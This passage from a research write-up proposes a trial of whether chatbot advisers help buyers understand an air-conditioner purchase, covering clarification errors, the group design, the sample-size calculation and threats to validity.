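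Some of the improvement could come from caution, since anyone who said "cannot tell" more often would gain on six of the ten questions. But people also did better on the answerable questions, so caution can't explain all of it. Extra time could also have helped, since the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study. The test came immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how long the learning lasts.

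### Clarifying without advising

People taking a comprehension test will sometimes ask what a question means. Whoever answers has to explain the question without giving away the answer.

*Clearing up confusion without biasing the subject* tests a chatbot for clearing up participants' confusion in economics experiments. It counts three kinds of error: giving advice, reasoning for the participant, and stating a wrong fact.

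| Reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| "A kilowatt-hour is the energy a one-kilowatt machine uses in an hour." | Clarifies |
| "Most people would go for C." | Advises |
| "Multiply the difference in power by the hours and the price, then compare that with the difference in purchase price." | Does the buyer's reasoning |
| "Assume that both machines last five years." | Gets a fact wrong |

The third reply would be excellent from an adviser because it teaches the buyer a reusable method, but it would ruin the measurement if given during a test. The adviser should therefore be free to teach before the test, and a separate, more limited helper should clarify the questions during it.

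Simulated participants pressed the chatbot for advice in 15-turn conversations, and it gave more than 40,000 replies across all versions. With the recommended medium-sized model, about 0.7% of replies contained advice or slanted language, and each of the other errors occurred in less than 0.2%. If errors are independent across replies, about one conversation in ten would contain advice or slanted language. Requests for a worked example led to the most errors. Real participants would probably press less hard, but they may also be confused in ways that the simulated ones weren't.

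### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would vary whether the adviser asks a question and whether it states its assumptions, which makes four groups. A fifth group would get the same product facts and a calculator, but no adviser.

Everyone gets a description of the same buyer, who will use the air conditioner for six hours a day during one hot month a year, pay $0.16 per kilowatt-hour and keep it for ten years. That is 180 hours a year, so A is $78 cheaper overall. In each adviser group, the adviser correctly assumes one hot month for a random half of the people and recommends A. For the other half, it assumes four months and wrongly recommends B. These people would see the following:

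| | Assumptions unstated | Assumptions stated |
|---|---|---|
| No question | "Get B. It saves you $138 over ten years." | "Get B. It saves you $138 over ten years, assuming six hours a day for four months a year at $0.16." |
| First asks, "How many hours a day will you run it in hot weather?" | The same answer | The same answer |

The adviser that doesn't ask correctly assumes six hours a day, so its advice fits as well as the advice from the adviser that asks. This lets researchers separate the effect of the question from the effect of a better-fitting answer. The wrong assumption concerns the same subject as the question, which is where Zheng and colleagues found the most missed flaws. The design leaves out the main benefit of asking, which is to correct a wrong guess, so researchers would have to measure that separately.

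Everyone then chooses a machine, rates the experience and takes the comprehension test, then takes the second version of the test a week later. The main result is the share of people who pass the second version. If advisers improve understanding, the groups with an adviser should pass more often than the group without one. If advisers distort it, people given the four-month assumption should pass less often than the group without an adviser and be more overconfident. If stating assumptions works, fewer people who see "four months" should buy B. If questions falsely reassure people, more of those who answered a question should buy B.

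Suppose half of one group would pass and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60%. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real one. The middle bracket measures how much pass-or-fail results vary by chance. Five groups need 1,925 people, or about 2,400 recruits if a fifth don't return after a week. To detect a rise of only five points, each group would need about 1,560 people.

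The design uses its participants efficiently because it can compare all 770 people who answer a question with the 770 who don't, which is enough to detect a difference of about seven points. It is much weaker at detecting whether one factor changes the effect of another. For example, stating assumptions may help more when they are wrong, but the design could reliably show this only if the benefit differed by about 14 points.

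### What could go wrong

The adviser could prepare buyers for the test without helping them understand the decision. If its designers know that the test includes a question about the break-even value, they can make the adviser repeat "375 hours" until buyers remember it. Testing buyers on new machines makes this harder, but the adviser could still drill them on one type of sum. The designers shouldn't see the questions, and the second test could include a different product, such as a heater.

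People could also learn from the first test. A buyer who has never heard of a break-even value will learn from the test that there is one, and Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer found that follow-up tasks made people judge their own understanding more realistically. Some people in each group should therefore take only the second test, to show how much taking the first test changes the results.

Simulated buyers can't replace people in this trial. A language model can already multiply hours by price, so it might pass without learning anything from the adviser, and it doesn't forget over a week. Simulated buyers can still help find mistakes in the adviser before the trial begins.

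Low stakes can make people careless, but small payments may not solve this. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. People with access to AI consulted it a little less, and their share of right answers rose from 10% to 17%, but they still almost never said they didn't know. Reminding them of the money before every question raised their share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people who had the same incentive and no AI.

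A trial with people about to buy an air conditioner would have realistic stakes and real uncertainty about hours of use. But researchers couldn't ethically let someone spend $450 on the wrong machine because of an assumption the researchers had introduced. They would have to correct the assumption before the purchase, which would teach the buyer that hours of use matter. For people who got bad advice, the test a week later would then partly measure what they learned from the researchers.
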